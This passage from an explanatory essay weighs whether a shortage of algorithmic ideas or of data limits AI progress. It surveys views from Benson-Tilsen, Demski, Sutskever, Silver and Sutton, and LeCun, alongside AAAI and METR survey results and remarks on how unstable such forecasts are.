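Even a real acceleration might be brief or narrow. If training consists of two processes that use equal computation and AI improves only one, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect faster progress first in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. Meanwhile, a shortage of data could hold back other abilities.

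### What researchers expect

Some researchers think a shortage of ideas is the main limit on AI progress. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 exchange with fellow AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through a long search with rich feedback, and he thinks people have found only a few. His evidence is that models learn inefficiently and do badly on truly new tasks. He contrasts them with children, who mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word for it.

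Demski agreed about many of the weaknesses but thought researchers could keep fixing them one at a time, since a failed attempt sets them back very little. He pointed out that developers had already moved from imitating text to learning from people's ratings, and then from answers that a computer can check. Each change removed a limit on what models could learn. He was also impressed that BabyLM's entrants had got good results from about as much text as a child is exposed to in words, although those tests cover a narrow range of skills. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in unfamiliar games has since weakened Benson-Tilsen's evidence, but playing those games is much simpler than inventing a new field of mathematics.

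Ilya Sutskever has stressed both limits at different times. In a talk in December 2024, he compared data to a fossil fuel, because there is only one internet. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he gave more weight to how much worse models generalise than people do, and said the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, which is close to the search view. He runs Safe Superintelligence, a company whose strategy depends on this kind of research.

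David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, put more emphasis on data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argued that human data was reaching its limits in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that future systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. LeCun wants to change both the data and the method. He argues that predicting text won't lead to human-level intelligence and that systems should learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, and he has co-founded a company to build such systems.

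Surveys don't settle the matter, because none seems to have asked researchers to choose between data and methods. The closest is a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025, in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Someone could give that answer because they expect data to run out or because they think the algorithms are wrong. In a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and colleagues asked about speed instead. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the pace of growth in effective computation would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, gave 8%.

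These opinions deserve some weight because the people who hold them have built or studied the systems. But many of them have money or years of work invested in one answer, and they draw different conclusions from the same facts. Epoch's first forecast of when text would run out moved by four years within two years, even though it rested on an explicit calculation. Broader judgements can be even less stable. Demski said his median date for superintelligence was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen, and only years away after he talked to people who expected it soon.
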